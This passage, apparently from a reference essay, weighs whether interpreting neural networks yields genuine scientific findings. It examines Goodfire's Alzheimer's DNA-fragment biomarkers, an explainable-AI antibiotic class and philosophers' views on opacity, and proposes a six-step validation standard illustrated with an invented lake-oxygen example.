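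As a precaution against this, Goodfire ranked the 354 regions within each person instead of using the raw measurements. The ranks would not change if handling lowered the share of short fragments by the same amount in every region, but they could change if it affected some regions more than others. For example, if short fragments make up 30% of the DNA from one region and 28% from another, lowering only the first figure to 25% reverses their order.

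The OPTIMA result is useful evidence because a chance difference in sample handling in the first cohort would probably not recur in the second. It could recur if both studies collected patients' blood differently from controls' blood, much as a shortcut that a model learns from X-rays can work at several hospitals. The best safeguard is to collect and process all the blood the same way and randomly mix patient and control samples in each sequencing run.

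Goodfire acknowledges most of these limits, including the "interpretability-to-biology gap". It says that its groups were small and came from a narrow population, and it describes the work as an early proof of concept. It also found that some of the informative regions lie near genes with known or plausible links to Alzheimer's, but says that further work must establish whether they matter. Prima Mente had already restricted the search to regions relevant to cell types involved in the disease, so the search was likely to find some such genes anyway.

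### Other evidence and the company's claim

Biologists were studying fragment length long before Goodfire examined Pleiades, mostly to detect cancer but also in some work on brain diseases. For example, Cui, Du and colleagues (2020), in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, studied 48 people with a recent stroke and 20 healthy people. Goodfire claims that the systematic use of fragment patterns in Alzheimer's is new.

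*Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, an undated record in the European Genome-phenome Archive, provides separate support for that use. It describes a study of 1,446 people in which researchers used fragment patterns to detect Alzheimer's in a group of 645. This suggests that DNA fragments carry information about the disease, and that researchers could find it without interpreting a network. But the record gives no accuracy figure, and the study did not test Goodfire's 11 measurements. It used many properties besides fragment length, such as where the fragments end.

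The same study found that fragment patterns change with age and in vascular, neurologic and inflammatory diseases. Inside Precision Medicine reports that other researchers have used these patterns to detect liver disease. A useful Alzheimer's test would therefore have to distinguish Alzheimer's from other conditions common in old age, and the comparison with Parkinson's covers only one of those conditions.

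Goodfire's marketing is less cautious than its research report. Its sales page *Life Sciences* calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences obtained from reverse-engineering a foundation model" and says that the new biomarkers outperformed earlier ones, without giving the intervals. Goodfire sells interpretability services and presents Prima Mente as a customer, so both companies have a commercial interest in the finding. *BioByte 146* summarises the work favourably but does not examine its statistics.

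Goodfire says that validation in larger cohorts is under way, and according to the customer story, a publication on the experimental validation will follow. GEN reports that Prima Mente is also using Pleiades in a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 sites in the UK. Such a study could test the 11 measurements if the companies fixed the regression in advance and then applied it to new patients. Testing only Pleiades would show whether the network can diagnose people, but not whether Goodfire correctly identified what the network had learned.

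The *Life Sciences* page describes another medical project, with the Mayo Clinic, in which Goodfire used the internals of a DNA model to predict which genetic variants cause disease. It reports state-of-the-art results on 839,000 variants from ClinVar, a public database of variants and their reported effects. The test compares the predictions with existing classifications rather than with the results of a new experiment.

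### A new class of antibiotics

Researchers can test an antibiotic more directly than a diagnostic pattern, because they can add a compound to bacteria and see whether the bacteria stop growing. *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Felix Wong and James Collins, 2023) describes a project that began by testing 39,312 compounds in the laboratory. The team measured whether each compound stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and whether it killed three types of human cell.

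The researchers trained graph networks on these results to predict a molecule's effect on bacteria or human cells. The networks represent each molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. The researchers then used the networks to score 12,076,365 other compounds, and kept those with high predicted antibiotic activity, low predicted toxicity, suitable chemical properties and structures unlike those of known antibiotics. About 0.03% of the compounds, 3,646 in all, passed these filters.

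To explain the predictions, the team searched for each molecule's "rationale", a part of the molecule that accounts for most of its score. The software repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and runs the network on what remains. For example, if a molecule scores 0.60, and one half scores 0.55 on its own while the other scores 0.05, the first half is the rationale. Like in silico mutagenesis, this method changes the input, and it has a similar weakness. The network learned from whole molecules, so its scores for fragments may be less reliable.

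The team computed rationales for 380 of the remaining compounds and tested compounds from this group in the laboratory. It then focused on one rationale, which two of the compounds shared. Both compounds worked against bacteria resistant to several drugs, including methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA). One also reduced MRSA in two kinds of infection in mice, including a thigh infection that is difficult to treat.

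These experiments are much stronger evidence than the Alzheimer's result because the team chose the compounds before knowing whether they would work, then applied them and observed the effect. The finding that one compound reduces MRSA in mice would stand even if the basis for the network's prediction were flawed.

### What the explanation added

Researchers can find an antibiotic from a model's ranking alone. Collins's laboratory had already used a graph neural network to discover halicin, and Wong and Collins list the method for explaining predictions among the later project's new features. The explanation was meant to identify a class of related molecules rather than a single promising one. Chemists can keep the part that the class shares and alter the rest to make a safer or more effective drug.

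Chemists can test whether the shared part is responsible for the activity. If it is, other molecules that contain it should often work, and molecules that lose it should usually fail. Two active compounds with the part in common are consistent with this, but they could share it for another reason. A better test would be to make new variants, altering the shared part in some and only the rest of the molecule in others.

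The laboratory results do not show how much the rationales contributed beyond the ranking. Wong and Collins write that testing showed a substantial increase in the rate of true discoveries, but that increase is for the whole approach, including the toxicity models and filters. Lynn Silver, a consultant who commented on the study in the same briefing, thought the system might improve the odds of finding new classes compared with *random* screening. To measure what the rationales contributed, researchers would have to compare them with other ways of choosing from the same ranked list. They could test compounds chosen by rationale against equally high-scoring compounds chosen without it, or against compounds grouped by ordinary chemical similarity.

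The class was new partly because the team had filtered the compounds for unfamiliar structures before computing the rationales. Any class it found among them was therefore likely to look unlike existing antibiotics.

The network's predictions also did not show how the compounds work. Wong and Collins describe their models as "mechanism agnostic", because the inputs are chemical structures and contain no information about the molecules the compounds bind to. Laboratory studies later found that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy. According to MIT News, halicin appears to work in a similar way, so the new class is new more in its chemical structure than in its effect on bacteria.

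The researchers here also have commercial interests. According to GEN, Wong co-founded the company Integrated Biosciences and Collins chairs its scientific advisory board. GEN also reports the researchers' claim to have found one of the first new classes of antibiotics in 60 years. Unlike Goodfire's report, the full study went through peer review at *Nature*.

A drug that works in mice is still at an early stage of development. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) write in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* that around 90% of candidates in traditional development fail in preclinical work or in the first phase of human trials, because they are toxic or do not work. Wong and Collins write that predictions of clinical potential would have to cover more kinds of bacteria and more realistic conditions, such as the presence of blood serum proteins.

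## What would count as a new scientific result

The antibiotic that worked in mice is a more secure result than the eleven blood measurements. Philosophers of science have debated in general terms what separates such cases and how much it matters that nobody can follow a network's calculation.

### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, draws on Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper's distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it. Duede argues that a network's opacity matters mainly when scientists present its output as the finding. If they use the output only to choose a hypothesis and then justify the hypothesis by other means, the opacity doesn't weaken the justification.

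His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. A team suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right for about 78% of the held-out knots, where guessing would give 25%. Gradients then showed that three of the measurements mattered most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and wrote a conjecture. They constructed knots that violated it and corrected it to a theorem:

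|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume × (injectivity radius)⁻³

Volume and injectivity radius are two other geometric measurements, and c is the same constant for all hyperbolic knots. The proof does not use the network, so it would be valid even if the network's predictions had been poor.

Duede's other example is much weaker. A neural network predicted where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the usual theory. Its predictions closely matched three measures of stress in the rock that, in Duede's account, geophysicists had not considered relevant. But Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, had already pointed out that the researchers who built the network published an AUROC of about 0.85 for these measures in 2017, a year before the network. A logistic regression on a single stress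 measure, with two fitted parameters, did as well as the network, which had 13,451. Another regression, on the distance from the rupture and the average slip of the fault, reached 0.86.

Duede's principle still holds, because the case for the stress measures never depended on the network. But the example doesn't count as a discovery, because the network looked informative only when compared with a weak baseline, as some single-cell models did. A network's faults can also do harm even when it is used only in the context of discovery. Mathematicians can reject a false conjecture about knots with one counterexample, but a laboratory may work for months on a false hypothesis about a protein.

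### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity is less of an obstacle to understanding than "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. Anyone can follow every step, but at first the model showed only how segregation *could* arise. Years later, researchers found some limited evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours do contribute to segregation in real cities.

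Sullivan then compares three networks she considers equally opaque. One recognises melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is well supported, at least for the mostly white skin in the training images.

The second model, deep patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because screening for diabetes is routine, so the fact that a patient was tested doesn't indicate illness. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

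The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five photographs per person, it had an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers presented this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although many of the cues came from grooming and how people pose for profile pictures. The link between the result and the theory is very weak, despite the high accuracy.

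The comparison shows that the link matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is unimportant. Schelling's rule is easy to state, so a sociologist knows what to look for in a real city. With a network, researchers have to find out what it responds to before they have a particular link to test. Goodfire, for example, had to identify fragment length inside Pleiades before it could test fragment length in a second group of patients. Sullivan accepts that some knowledge of the network is necessary, and thinks indirect checks such as attribution maps can supply it. That seems optimistic, since the maps of the retina showed which areas the network relied on but not what it detected there.

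Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that Sullivan overstates how much these networks explain. In Jensen's view, "mechanism uncertainty" hinders understanding. This means that the network has revealed that some quantities depend on others, but nobody knows what causes the dependence. Jensen therefore treats networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity in the data but not what produces it. This describes the retina study well, since more photographs would strengthen the evidence for the link between sex and vessel branches without revealing its cause.

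### Discovery without understanding

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, distinguish three roles that a computer can have in science:

- As an instrument, it shows what experiments cannot reach. Simulations of the coronavirus spike protein, for example, revealed new functions of the sugars attached to it.
- As a source of inspiration, it produces surprises that people then explain. A computer search for the structure of ammonia at high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ instead of the expected dense NH₃. Chemists recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, an idea they could apply to other substances without a simulation.
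- As an agent of understanding, it would reach the general idea by itself. Krenn and colleagues knew of no example in 2022.

Krenn and colleagues take their definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Newton's law of gravity qualifies, because anyone who knows it can see that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A regression on eleven measurements of DNA fragments would not qualify, even if its diagnoses were perfect. Similarly, Krenn and colleagues argue that finding a material that revolutionised batteries would be a great discovery, but chemists would gain understanding only if they could use the principle behind it elsewhere.

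In one proposed test of whether a machine understands a theory, the machine teaches the theory to a human student, and a referee then questions both of them separately. If the referee finds no difference in the quality of their explanations, the machine counts as understanding the theory. A model that only makes forecasts could not take this test. It can serve as an instrument or a source of inspiration, but people have to supply the understanding.

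Krenn and colleagues also explain why rediscovering a known law is poor evidence that a method will find unknown ones. Researchers who know the answer may build it into the method without noticing, for instance through how they represent the data. The team that gave its orbit transformer only two past positions knew it was building in the answer.

### Reading a network or building a different one

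Posner and colleagues hold that interpretability is about the model rather than the world, and they attribute this problem to training. They illustrate the gap between prediction and explanation with a flagpole. Given the angle of the sun, you can calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow as reliably as the shadow's length from the pole's height. The pole explains the shadow and not the other way around, but training would reward both calculations equally.

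They therefore propose "mechanistic world models", which would learn a library of reusable mechanisms. Each mechanism is a function with slots for particular kinds of quantity. A gravity mechanism, for example, might have slots for two masses and a distance, and give a force. To describe a new solar system, the model would put new bodies into the slots and keep the function. Training would minimise

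prediction error + complexity of the variables and mechanisms + penalty for not reusing mechanisms

The orbit experiments give this some support, since built-in structure helped researchers recover the law of gravity. But the full proposal remains untested. Posner and colleagues say that no existing system has all the parts, and they leave open whether larger predictive models might develop mechanisms without special design. A preference for simple mechanisms would not guarantee true ones. Different sets of mechanisms could fit the same data (underspecification), so researchers would still have to test them outside the model.

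In *Position*, a 2024 workshop paper, Oh defends interpreting trained networks. Interpretation suggests a hypothesis about the phenomenon, and an experiment then tests it. This is a good answer to Posner and colleagues, whose objection applies only to people who stop at the interpretation. Biologists were able to use features of a protein model in this way to choose residues for testing.

Oh's comparison with human experts is less convincing. Studies have found that the reasons experts give often differ from what they attend to, and people trust their judgments anyway because of their record. But a good record is a reason to trust an expert's judgments, not their explanations, and extraction is supposed to provide explanations. Oh's "bounded factivity" is a more useful safeguard, under which an interpretation counts as true only within stated limits and after empirical tests.

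Scientists may fail to notice that such tests are missing. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they understand something more deeply than they do. A label such as "cyclone feature" could encourage this by putting a familiar word in place of an unknown calculation. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit their AI tools. Extraction could have this effect if it drew attention to questions with large data archives. In the illusion of objectivity, scientists believe a tool has no standpoint, although it carries assumptions from its developers and training data.

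Messeri and Crockett argue that more advanced models would not remove these risks, because the illusions come from how scientists decide what to trust. They add that convincingly human-like tools might make the risks worse. A forecasting model that outputs only pressures and winds has less of this human-like appeal, but a language model's fluent description of its features could restore it.

### A predicted structure as a result

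A protein structure predictor gives scientists structures they want to know, even if nobody interprets the network. Krenn and colleagues call AlphaFold an oracle and say it has not directly provided new understanding. Duede mentions protein folding as a case where the network's output is itself the finding and so needs justification. He thinks accuracy on held-out data usually provides less justification than most disciplines require.

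That standard seems too strict for a single structure. A predicted structure is a claim about one kind of molecule, written as a list of atomic positions, and an experimenter can check it without the network. Scientists also accept readings from instruments they can't explain in detail, if someone has checked them on known cases. A predictor with a good record on similar proteins deserves the same kind of trust, and its prediction can count as a result, with a stated chance of error.

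The record provides little evidence about unfamiliar cases, such as the shortened myoglobin and the altered binding sites. A prediction for such a case is a hypothesis until somebody measures the structure.

Even for familiar proteins, how much error is acceptable depends on how the predictions are used. Suppose that 90% of predictions are right and that the errors are independent. If a biologist's argument needs ten predictions to be right, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten are. A single mistake would do little harm to a biologist using the predictions to choose which of ten experiments to run first.

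An accurate structure is also a result about the protein's shape only. Whether the network has learned why proteins fold is another claim.

### A graded standard

The six steps below are this reference's own synthesis of the positions and experiments described above. None of the authors discussed here proposes them as a set. The number of steps needed to support a finding depends on the claim being made.

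| Step | Error it excludes | Findings that can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| People can state the finding without the model | Mistaking a label or an internal pattern for a claim | Skills that people learn from examples, such as the chess concepts |
| It was absent from the labels and the literature | Mistaking a rediscovery for a new result | Tests of a method, or new evidence on a disputed claim |
| The model uses it | Crediting the model with relying on a by-product | Claims about the world alone |
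| It holds in data collected later and elsewhere | Chance, leakage and the quirks of one archive | Mathematical proofs |
| It survives an intervention in the world | Mistaking a correlation for a cause | Diagnostic signs and other claims of association |
| Others reproduce it without the model | One team's mistakes and unnoticed choices, and circular confirmation | None, though an urgent decision may have to come first |

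*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022), a conference abstract, describes cases in which translating a model's output into scientific concepts requires theoretical assumptions about the subject the model was supposed to clarify. Those assumptions may then become part of the finding. Stating the finding in measurable quantities reduces this risk, because other scientists can check the measurements even if they reject the concepts used to interpret them.

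People most often misjudge where the third step, checking that the model uses the finding, is needed. A finding can be true even if the model doesn't use it. The knot theorem would hold even if the network had relied on something else, and a blood test works or fails regardless of how Pleiades makes its diagnoses. But the step is essential for claims about the model itself, such as that a weather model will handle a new climate because it relies on the right physics.

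Researchers in some sciences cannot carry out the fifth step directly. Astronomers can't move a planet to see what happens, so they rely on natural changes and on predictions of events that nobody has yet observed. For a mathematical theorem, the sixth step is for other mathematicians to check the proof.

How strictly to apply each step depends on how serious a mistake would be. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that a greater risk of harm from error requires both stronger external validation and more transparency. A suggestion for a student's next experiment may need only the first two steps. A diagnostic test can skip the intervention, but it must be checked on large groups of new patients.

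### Six steps for an invented finding

Suppose a neural network predicts the next day's oxygen level near the bottom of 200 lakes from hourly records of wind, sunlight and temperature. A sudden fall in oxygen, or crash, can kill fish. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the network and find a feature, which they call "crash warning", that becomes active a few days before many crashes.

The name fails the first step, because only someone with the network can tell when the feature is active. The researchers compare the days when it is active and find that these days follow calm nights. They then claim that, for the same average wind over 24 hours, a crash within five days is more likely if the calm hours fall at night. Anyone with a wind gauge and an oxygen sensor can test this claim.

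A literature search shows that biologists already know calm weather can deprive deep water of oxygen, because wind helps mix oxygen-rich surface water downward. Only the part about nights is new. Nobody has compared calm nights with calm days, and the lake records contain no label for either.

For the third step, the researchers switch the feature off during 100 calm spells, and the forecasts hardly change. The network may not use the feature, or another part of the network may compensate when it is off. Either way, the researchers can't claim that the network predicts crashes from calm nights. This result doesn't weaken their claim about lakes.

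In the original records, crashes followed 24% of the calm-night spells and 6% of the calm-day spells. Over the next two summers, in another country, they followed 36 of 200 calm-night spells (18%) and 14 of 200 calm-day spells (7%). The difference shrank from 18 percentage points to 11, as often happens when researchers pick out a striking pattern and test it again. Its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 17 points if the spells are independent, and is somewhat wider if several come from the same lake. This is enough for a warning system, which needs only a reliable association.

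Heat might be the real cause of crashes that follow calm nights, because calm nights often come with high pressure, which also brings hot, sunny days. To test this, the researchers install mechanical mixers in 40 flooded quarries. They run the mixers at night in 20 quarries chosen at random, and for the same number of hours by day in the other 20. Crashes occur in three of the night-mixed quarries and ten of the day-mixed ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Both groups have the same weather, so heat does not explain the difference, but a larger experiment would make the result more secure.

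Finally, a second group, which has never run the network, compares calm nights with calm days in 80 other lakes. It finds the effect in lakes deeper than five metres and no sign of it in shallower ones. The first team's tests could not have revealed this limit, because the lakes it studied in both countries and the quarries were all deep.
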